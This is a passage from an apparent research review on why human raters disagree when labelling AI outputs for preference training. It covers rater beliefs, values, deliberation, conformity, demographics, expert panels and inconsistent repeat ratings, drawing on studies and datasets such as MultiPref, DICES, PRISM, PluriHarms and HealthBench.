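| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with accurate beliefs produced the highest return at three of the four true rates. The exception was a true rate of 0.1, where raters who assumed a perfect agent produced a return of 3.11, against 1.47 for raters who had the rate right. Assuming 0.1 did worse than assuming 0 at every true rate. When the true rate was 0.3, accurate raters did slightly better than those who assumed perfection, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

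Dandekar and colleagues conclude that assuming the agent is perfect leads to worse results once the agent is clumsy enough, because the agent learns to walk too close to the cliff. The numbers support this for the two clumsier agents, but they don't support the idea that bringing a rater's belief closer to the truth always improves the result. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either, since it only limits how bad the result can be.

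### A safe or an unsafe video first

These raters were simulated, so Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each clip showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

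People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If we ignore ties, this means a random person who saw the crashes would be more cautious than a random person who saw the good driving about 66% of the time. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either the crash group (p = 0.229) or the good-driving group (p = 0.847), so the evidence rests on a contrast between two rather extreme videos.

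The result also rests on only about half of the participants. Of 259 people, 146 passed the checks, which required them to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light, and to be extremely confident in those preferences. The researchers then dropped eight of them at random to make the groups equal, leaving 138, and counted only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

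Dandekar and colleagues defend the confidence filter by arguing that unsure answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing or have lost interest. They add that their statistical tests were conservative, which protects against chance findings but not against selection, the bigger worry here. The filters came after the videos, so the videos may have affected whose answers were kept. If the crashes made some people who like fast driving less sure of themselves, their answers would drop out, and the remaining answers in that group would look more cautious even if nobody had changed their mind. A company would also normally train on the unsure answers, where the effect might be larger or smaller.

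Alternatively, the crash video may simply have put accidents in people's minds. After watching, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated how safe each comment made the car sound. Comments from the crash group scored lower. This suggests that the video changed what people thought of the car, but people who have just seen a crash will probably write about crashes whatever they think of the car. Every pair that counted in this study traded speed against caution. A better check would add pairs in which the car's skill makes no difference. If the video works by changing beliefs about the car, choices on those pairs should stay the same, whereas a general mood of caution might affect them too.

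So raters' beliefs about an agent's ability probably affect their labels modestly. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters a representative sample of the current agent's behavior before they judge it. Hiding its failures would steer the raters by giving them a false picture of its ability.

### Telling raters who is asking

The pharmacist and the former moderator in the medicine example disagreed about who had sent the question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters no longer have to guess who is asking. One of their questions is "Is coffee good for you?", which may need a different answer for someone with high blood pressure. For each vague question, language models wrote follow-up questions about the user and what the user wanted, each with several possible answers. The researchers then picked one consistent combination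 of answers as the context.

Three people then compared each pair of answers. Some saw only the question, some also saw the context, and some saw the context and answers that the models had written with access to it. Agreement here means the share of judgments that matched the most common verdict, excluding ties.

| Models compared | No context | Only raters saw it | Raters and models saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
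| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons, but only the 8.7-point rise for Claude and Llama in the last column was statistically significant. The middle column is the cleaner test of raters' beliefs because its answers were still written without context. None of its three gains was significant, though 100 questions per pair may be too few to detect gains of three to five points. Malaviya and colleagues also used AI judges, whose agreement rose by 8 to 11 points in the same setting, and each of those gains was significant.

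The human percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on average by this kind of measure, since at least two of them always match. If each also declared a tie one time in ten, they would score about 69%. Without context, the raters therefore agreed about as often as expected by chance, and with context they agreed only a little more often.

Context changed some rankings too. Without it, human raters preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the raters saw the context, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%. They preferred GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when the models had also used the context, which could just mean that GPT-4o used it better. For AI judges, seeing the context was enough to reverse the order in all three pairs.

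Another difficulty with crediting the gains to beliefs about the user is that raters who saw the context also had to check whether each answer met each of the user's stated needs. A checklist can increase agreement even among raters who never had different users in mind. Malaviya and colleagues found that raters with context gave fewer reasons about style and more about content, but either the beliefs or the checklist could explain this. A third group that used a checklist of general qualities, with nothing about the user, would help separate the two effects.

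### Letting raters argue

Raters who talk to each other can find out which assumptions they don't share. Aumann's theorem concerns people who exchange only probabilities, whereas raters in a discussion can also point to a line that someone else missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 online workers decide whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. They then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each member privately gave a final answer, which could be "irresolvable".

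The analysis covers 308 groups, some of which had lost a member. In about half of the 136 groups that still had all three, the members ended up agreeing with the original majority, so at least about half of these disagreements were resolved. Any groups that agreed with the dissenter instead would raise that share.

Members also chose reasons for their disagreement from a list. Other things equal, when everyone in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of closing the case were about one-ninth of what they were when nobody did. The odds were about a quarter as high when everyone blamed unclear definitions, and also when everyone blamed a text that pointed both ways. Blaming missing context didn't significantly lower the odds. Among closed cases with a known answer, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to have reached the right one.

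We would expect roughly this result if discussion resolves differences in information but not differences in values or in how people read the question. However, members gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may well decide that the matter was one of taste all along. The sarcasm cases were also no harder to resolve than the factual ones, although they should have been more subjective.

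Discussion works best where there is a right answer that someone can demonstrate. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which workers argue over several turns. Their individual accuracy on a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. On a task about people and places, the gain was 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that allowed only one round of argument. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a paper on errors in labelled data, two experts discussed the examples they had disagreed on and settled nearly all of them.

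Other groups did less well. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, looked at 100 groups of people discussing a logic puzzle with a correct answer. Between 24% and 57% of the groups reached consensus, depending on how one counts members who said little. About a fifth of participants never posted.

The trials closest to ordinary rating work involve text written by language models. *FactPICO* (2024) had evaluators check plain-language summaries of medical research. Clearer instructions helped, but the evaluators still disagreed a good deal about how the summaries described patients and outcomes. They talked through the worst cases and agreed on how to rate them. Afterwards they agreed more often, including on 15 new documents they hadn't discussed, apparently because they had settled how to read the questions.

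Experts judging chatbots' replies about mental health were harder to bring into agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports low agreement even after a 90-minute session to align the experts' use of the scale. When rating boundaries, one expert gave 92% of replies a 2, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to different views of what an AI must disclaim. The session took place before the ratings and didn't cover the disputed replies, so we don't know how discussing them would have affected agreement. According to the paper, more discussion might only produce conformity.

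### Whether raters learn or just go along

Raters can change their labels without changing their beliefs, either by going along with other raters or by following a hint about what the researchers want. If most of these results came about that way, the results are poor evidence about background hypotheses.

Raters follow hints. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw labels suggested by GPT-4 mostly accepted them, and the overlap between their majority labels and the model's rose by 40% or more. The five annotators were unanimous most often when the suggestions were already filled in on the screen. That looks more like deference or saving effort than like five people finding the same evidence convincing. The results were more mixed in *When Models Disagree* (2026), where one annotator saw four models' labels for 40 public comments and revised 21 labels. Twelve revisions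 moved towards a description that a model had used, and the other nine were new.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested for conformity by checking whether groups usually ended up with the original majority's answer. They found no such tendency and concluded that their method discouraged groupthink. The test is weak because it puts groups that stayed divided in the same category as groups that adopted the dissenter's answer. In the divided groups, some members could have given in to the majority while others held out. The researchers had also offered 50 cents for each case in which everyone chose the correct answer, which gave people a reason to agree.

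Their control groups provide better evidence. Some workers saw how the others had voted but couldn't discuss it, and some reconsidered their answers alone. Neither group became more accurate, but the workers who discussed their answers did. The control groups were small, with 26 and 24 people, but the result suggests that accuracy improved because of the arguments rather than the vote count. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* provides similar evidence from two experts. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went in one direction, apparently because one expert had caught a contradiction that the other had missed. If they had been taking turns to give in, we would expect a more even split.

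People might also agree in public without changing their private opinion. *DEBATE* (2025), a study of opinion change in groups of four, compared what people posted with what they privately reported. In 20 groups, disagreement fell by 0.12 in the posts and by 0.11 in private, so there was little sign that people were only pretending to agree. However, they were discussing opinions rather than rating anything.

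*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding that fits the belief explanation least well. Participants learned to score a delivery game in which each move cost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. They then chose between clips of a vehicle playing the game. One group saw each clip's total points, another saw its regret, meaning how far the vehicle fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw neither. The researchers never told anyone to use the numbers, but the two groups that saw them made choices more consistent with the measure they were shown. Training people to use one measure also shifted their choices towards it, and rewording the question did so in some cases.

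Everyone in this experiment had learned the same scoring rules and how the game worked. The numbers seem to have changed how people interpreted the question, with one group answering "which vehicle earned more?" and another "which vehicle played better?" A change in labels alone therefore doesn't show that beliefs about the world have changed, which is why the driving study needs its evidence about what participants thought of the car.

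Raters' beliefs about what their labels are for can also affect their judgments. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people accept or reject offers to split a few dollars. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when it cost them money. This could be a reasonable response to that belief, since a choice that trains an AI has wider effects. But according to WashU, the researchers' university, people kept doing this after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. If the belief alone had caused the change, they should have gone back to their earlier behavior, so habit probably explains part of it.

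Across these experiments, most changes in judgment look like learning when people argue about something they can check, but many look like conformity when a screen shows a suggested answer. Researchers can reduce the pressure to conform by letting raters respond to each other's reasons without having to agree. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators saw one another's labels and explanations anonymously, and each decided independently which ones made sense.

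### Models that separate beliefs from goals

If raters' beliefs affect their labels, a reward model that ignores those beliefs may learn the wrong goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer A. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that they like the left edge.

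Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip as the reward earned during it plus V, the further reward the person expects from where the clip ends. If each step costs one point, A scores −1 + V(left edge) and B scores −2 + V(end of B). The false belief raises V at the left edge but doesn't change the reward for being there. They prove that if a reward function and a V together reproduce all of the person's choices between clips, the reward function ranks whole futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The theorem assumes that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over whole futures, that the person ranks clips by the futures they imagine will follow, and that the person doesn't expect any clip to affect the long run permanently.

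This works because the same situation can come at the end of one clip and in the middle of another, which lets the learner separate reward from expectation. Raters usually judge a chatbot's answer once, as a whole. The label reflects only the sum of reward and expectation, and many combinations of goals and beliefs would fit it equally well.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead assumes that we know how the rater forms beliefs. In its model, a rater sees part of what an AI did, forms a belief about features of the whole, and gives feedback according to how much they value those features. For example, someone might praise a program because they believe it passed its tests. A developer who knows this can learn that the rater values working code, and avoid rewarding code that merely looks tested. Even when the beliefs are known, the feedback may fit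 more than one set of values. The paper gives the conditions under which this ambiguity disappears.

Companies rarely know what their raters believe, but they could ask. In the medicine example, suppose a rater picks the guarded answer and agrees with the other scores in the table. If this rater thinks 25% of askers can't use the figure safely, the choice shows only that they score the harm below −16. If they thought the share was 5%, they would have to score the harm below −112 to make the same choice.

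## Reasons for disagreement found in preference datasets and expert panels

Experiments can show that changing a rater's beliefs changes some verdicts, but not how often different beliefs cause disagreements in everyday rating work. To find that out, researchers have examined existing ratings and tried to work out why they differ.

### Ten causes of split preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons for disagreement in detail, using two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, either calling a tie or choosing a winner and marking it as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's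 score from the other's, counting a gap of one point as slight and anything larger as significant. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement, which the original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

A pair of answers counted as a disagreement if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this rule, raters disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or more than 30% overall. Some of these disagreements were strong clashes, in which each answer was significantly preferred by at least one rater. Strong clashes were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of all pairs) than in MultiPref (11%), even though raters disagreed less often in HelpSteer2.

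The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes: the task, the style of the answers, refusals and errors. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 disputed pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a pair. They agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

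The table gives the share of disputed pairs with each cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate beliefs from values, so the last column is an interpretation of their results.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Reading of the task |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% | Unclear |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% | Values (taste), or reading of the task |
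| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Values (taste) |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Background hypothesis |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Background hypothesis or values |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Background hypothesis or error |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Background hypothesis or values |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% | Mostly values |
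| Errors | Faults in the answers | 14% | 24% | Partly error |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so a typical disputed pair had more than one cause. The shares are rough, because even with 100 pairs from a dataset, a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

### Beliefs, values, readings and errors

The clearest example of raters relying on a background hypothesis is when they judge how complex an answer should be. A user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted to know what it meant. One answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other focused on the absurd consequences of applying quantum theory. Which answer is better depends on how much physics the user already knows, which the raters had to guess.

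When requests were underspecified, the raters differed over what the user wanted. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduced itself in character, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are sensible readings of the request. Disagreements over aesthetic taste are also fairly easy to classify. Two raters who prefer different "Jabberwocky"-style recipes for refried beans probably don't disagree about any fact, although they may have formed their preferences on the spot.

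Length is the most common cause of disagreement and the hardest to classify. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A rater might choose the short one because they like brevity (a value), because they picture someone standing in a jewellery shop (a background hypothesis), or because they take "helpful" to mean quick to use (a reading of the instructions). All three reasons produce the same label. Background hypotheses could be involved in about a tenth of the disagreements or in well over half, depending on how we classify length and refusals.

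Refusals raise the same difficulty as the medicine question. One user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. A rater who wanted the model to object may have been worried about who was asking, or may have given more weight to the harm. When raters compared two refusals, their disagreement was more likely to be about tone or how much a model should explain its refusal.

The error class covers hallucinations (invented facts), garbled output and other faults in the answers, whereas "rater error" usually means a mistake by the rater. If one rater missed a fault that another noticed, the first rater made a mistake. But both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered. So the finding that errors played a part in under a quarter of disagreements doesn't mean that raters made mistakes in that share of them.

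The true share of rater error could be lower, but it could also be higher, because the list has no category for carelessness. If a bored rater clicked the wrong necklace answer, a coder who saw one long answer and one short one would reasonably attribute the disagreement to length. Zhang and colleagues coded only pairs that raters had disagreed about, so we can't tell whether length differs less in pairs that raters agree on. If 40% of the pairs they agree on also differ noticeably in length, then length explains much less of the disagreement than it appears to in the table. The result is therefore weaker evidence against careless raters than it first appears, though we can see from the examples that many disagreements could have a sensible explanation.

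### Disagreements that the answers leave out

Style may also dominate the table because raters can only disagree about differences they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four answers to each. The researchers prepared two answers that expressed opposite values and a third that balanced them, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. For instance, a chatbot can comfort a grieving person by appealing to their faith or by saying that healing takes time.

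In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share preferred each combination of values. A rater's country would therefore leave much of the disagreement unexplained. The 21 language models in the study were far more alike, and in English nearly all gave secular and self-expressive answers. On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

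The researchers used that method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Two raters with opposite religious views can't show that difference by choosing between two secular answers, though they can still disagree about formatting, such as the use of bullet points. A dataset of ordinary model answers may therefore understate how much its raters' values differ.

### How far a rater's background predicts the verdict

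If values or life experience cause disagreements, knowing who the raters are should help. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 judgments per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

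The majority of these raters disagreed with a safety expert's label in 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert thought the conversation unsafe and the majority thought it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Random slips by individuals would rarely change the majority view of 104 people, so something must have pushed many raters the same way. The experts write the safety guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard. Haste could also explain the gap, because a rater in a hurry would click "no", and answering "no" to all 16 safety questions marked a conversation as safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from noise.

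One study found that some demographic traits matter more than others, but the pattern depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed with each other most by a standard measure of reliability, while white raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular verdict.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters' backgrounds explain their judgments of harm. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline requests, such as one asking which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Features of the request, such as whether it involved danger to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers also considered combinations of traits.

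The figures are small partly because most people, whoever they are, find some requests much worse than others. But even after setting aside the 27.3% of variation that comes from these shared differences, traits account for only about 3% of what remains, or 9% when combinations of traits are included. The 9% is probably too high, because the model fitted 24 predictors to data from only 100 people. The rest of the variation reflects a mix of unmeasured beliefs and values and people's own inconsistency.

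People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These results don't show whether the traits affect ratings through raters' beliefs or their values. Someone who has suffered online abuse may know better how often an ugly message leads to a real threat, or may care more about preventing one.

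People's stated values are also a weak guide to how they rate answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and then had them talk to language models about subjects of their choice. In the survey, most participants agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they were split on whether a model should reflect their values (mean 54 out of 100, standard deviation 26). These general priorities correlated only weakly with how participants later rated their favourite answer on the same qualities, and with the reasons they gave for choosing it. This may be because what people want depends on the conversation. For example, someone who values creativity in general may not want it in an answer about tax.

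People in PRISM chose different topics, so some apparent differences in taste could come from a model being better at one topic than another. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for people who had asked the same question, and found that they still preferred different answers. One such group was made up of seven religious and seven non-religious participants who had all asked whether God exists. Even the most popular model in the American sample would come first only 45% of the time in a contest with three others picked at random. Some models also ranked much higher or lower in particular regions, but the rankings changed a lot from one random sample of 100 people to another, so any single regional shift is weak evidence.

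Asking people about their opinions can improve predictions of their ratings beyond what demographics allow. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts how individuals would label texts in subjective tasks. A model that used only the text missed each person's rating by 0.88 points on average. Adding demographic information reduced this error to 0.79, and adding survey answers as well reduced it to 0.69, though most of the error remained.

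Disagreement that demographics fail to predict isn't necessarily noise. The pharmacist and the former moderator could be the same age, sex and nationality and vote for the same party. Standard demographic questions wouldn't reveal how their jobs shaped their picture of the person asking.

### Asking people for their reasons

A more direct approach is to collect reasons along with the ratings. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to requests where the ideal answer may be subjective. Each person ranked four answers to each request, explained the ranking, and wrote their own criteria. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or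 graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, as one model interpreted them, not agreement among the participants. The other 20% could come from a minority who consistently disagree with the rules, or from all participants disagreeing occasionally. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that many participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. The participants' reasons were still useful because a researcher could read them and propose changes to the Model Spec. An AI model then checked whether participants' comments supported each change, but nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

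Raters' reasons can also show that a disagreement is partly a product of the rating form. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers separately, with a short justification. The paper's example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Two people who know this can still give different dates because they read the question differently. Each might accept the other's answer, but a form that made them choose one would record a disagreement.

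Each of the 107 requests had three answers, which three people judged. For 79% of the requests, at least two answers had majority support. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid points of view, but random judgments would produce a similar result. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of requests would have had at least two answers with majority support. The written justifications are therefore much better evidence than the count.

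Asking people to judge political slant is one way to separate what they see in an answer from whether they like it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a survey by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that they made 180,126 evaluations. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven.

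So the two parties mostly agreed about the direction of the slant and disagreed about its degree. If people judged neutrality purely by distance from their own opinions, Democrats should have found many of these answers neutral or even right-leaning. But a Democrat and a Republican who agree that an answer on the death penalty leans left may still disagree about whether it is a good answer. Hall chose that topic as one where people might accept the same facts but differ over which values matter most. A label that records only which answer someone preferred would not show how much these two agree on.

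### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Paid crowdworkers may be in a hurry or lack knowledge, so experts provide a useful comparison. The experts mentioned earlier who disagreed about mental-health replies were three certified psychiatrists. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), each rated 360 answers from four language models on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. The researchers invented the prompts, basing them on clinical scales and varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them.

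The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the model acknowledged its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor.

The experts differed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. On the five-point scale, ratings of both kinds were about 0.60 points from the experts' average, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small. The disagreement is still worrying because bad answers about hallucinations or suicide could do the most damage.

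In interviews after they rated the answers, the psychiatrists described three approaches. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly lenient with answers that passed. Expert B cared most about whether an answer would lead someone to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could make them close the chat for good. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Since a model can't know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

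The experts' conflicting clinical philosophies include factual claims about whether cold replies drive users away and whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI makes them safer. Jafari and colleagues therefore seem too quick to conclude that better measurement can't reconcile these philosophies. Expert B also described a background hypothesis almost exactly when he or she told the interviewer that raters have to picture the person receiving the answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The disagreement over boundaries may be partly about how to read the rating scale. A rule on whether a model must state that it is an AI would probably remove much of it, though A and C could still disagree about whether the rule was wise.

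The large gaps on boundaries also don't mean that the experts would choose opposite answers in a direct comparison. Expert C gave 92% of replies a 2, so C would mostly have called a tie. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but that is barely above C's usual rate, so it adds little evidence that the two ranked answers differently.

The harm ratings are also ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treat a high harm score as meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging more than 4.7. Depending on which definition the raters followed, C judged the answers either more harmful or safer than the other raters did, so these scores can't support the claim that C's ratings fit a single strict outlook.

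### Physicians judging narrower questions

HealthBench is a test of medical AI in which physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as one on emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two answering at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

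Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. The three psychiatrists differed much more in how strict they were. One likely reason is that the physicians answered a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion, which leaves less room for personal standards than the psychiatrists' five-point scale for empathy. A panel of three can also happen to include one very strict person.

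Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to individual cases and compare it with the "pattern noise" that researchers find in professional judgments. But their model has no term for the quality of each answer, so the 81.8% includes legitimate variation between good and bad answers as well as the physicians' disagreements about them. We shouldn't take it as a measure of noise.

The most useful result is that physicians disagreed more often when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. A separate group of physicians had marked these prompts, along with those that raised questions medicine hasn't settled. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while unsettled medical questions made no difference (odds ratio 1.01). This suggests that physicians often disagree because they fill in missing details differently, rather than mainly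 because they hold rival medical opinions, although on unsettled questions they may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty. The effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreements had some other cause.

### What expert panels can and can't rule out

If raters disagreed mainly because they lacked knowledge or were careless, trained physicians should agree much more than these did. The psychiatrists had practised on shared examples and had detailed descriptions of each score in front of them. Their differences were also consistent. Expert A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, a gap that careless clicking wouldn't normally produce. Persistent disagreement among experts also fits the theory's prediction about veteran raters, though neither study tested that prediction.

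Experts can also be inattentive. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores, enough to cause fatigue, and rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how often an expert would have scored the same answer differently on another day. Three people are also too few to show how common their approaches are. All three trained in the United States, and Expert C's strictness might reflect an approach that many psychiatrists share or just one person's habits. It would take a much larger panel to find out which.

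### Reasons worked out afterwards

In most of this research, the explanations for disagreement came after the ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred causes from the text of the answers without asking the raters. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the experts, but only after the rating was finished, and used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found in the scores. People asked to explain 360 judgments will tend to describe a consistent philosophy, even if they made some on a hunch. Xu and colleagues, who argue for preserving disagreement in datasets, accept that it is still difficult to distinguish from error in practice.

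This objection applies less to the HealthBench finding on missing context, because physicians marked the prompts in a separate process and didn't choose the marks to explain the splits. Community Alignment also helps, because raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, though these explanations can still be justifications for choices already made. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything. A company could also ask raters, before they see any answers, who they think sent the request and how bad a harmful outcome would be. It could then test the explanation by checking whether raters' replies predict their verdicts on new requests.

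## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Repeat ratings, which the study of the three psychiatrists lacked, provide a benchmark for disagreement between raters. If all raters lean the same way on every question and differ only through noise, two raters should disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers. If raters match their own earlier answers much more often than they match anyone else's, they must differ in some lasting way.

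### Answering without an opinion

The case for noise is much older than RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Coherent opinions that political scientists failed to recognise wouldn't explain this, because people who held them should still have repeated them, and many people didn't repeat their answers. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the profile *Philip Converse*.

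People without an opinion often answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, but a rater who has to pick a winner doesn't have that option.

Psychologists have found another kind of instability among people who care about the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B, yet give B the higher value when asked to put a number on each. People also choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Slovic argued in 1995 that these are constructed preferences, since people often have no complete ranking in their heads.

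### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used text-similarity software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

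Some of the conflicts are large. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

The researchers then examined 44 conflicts in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

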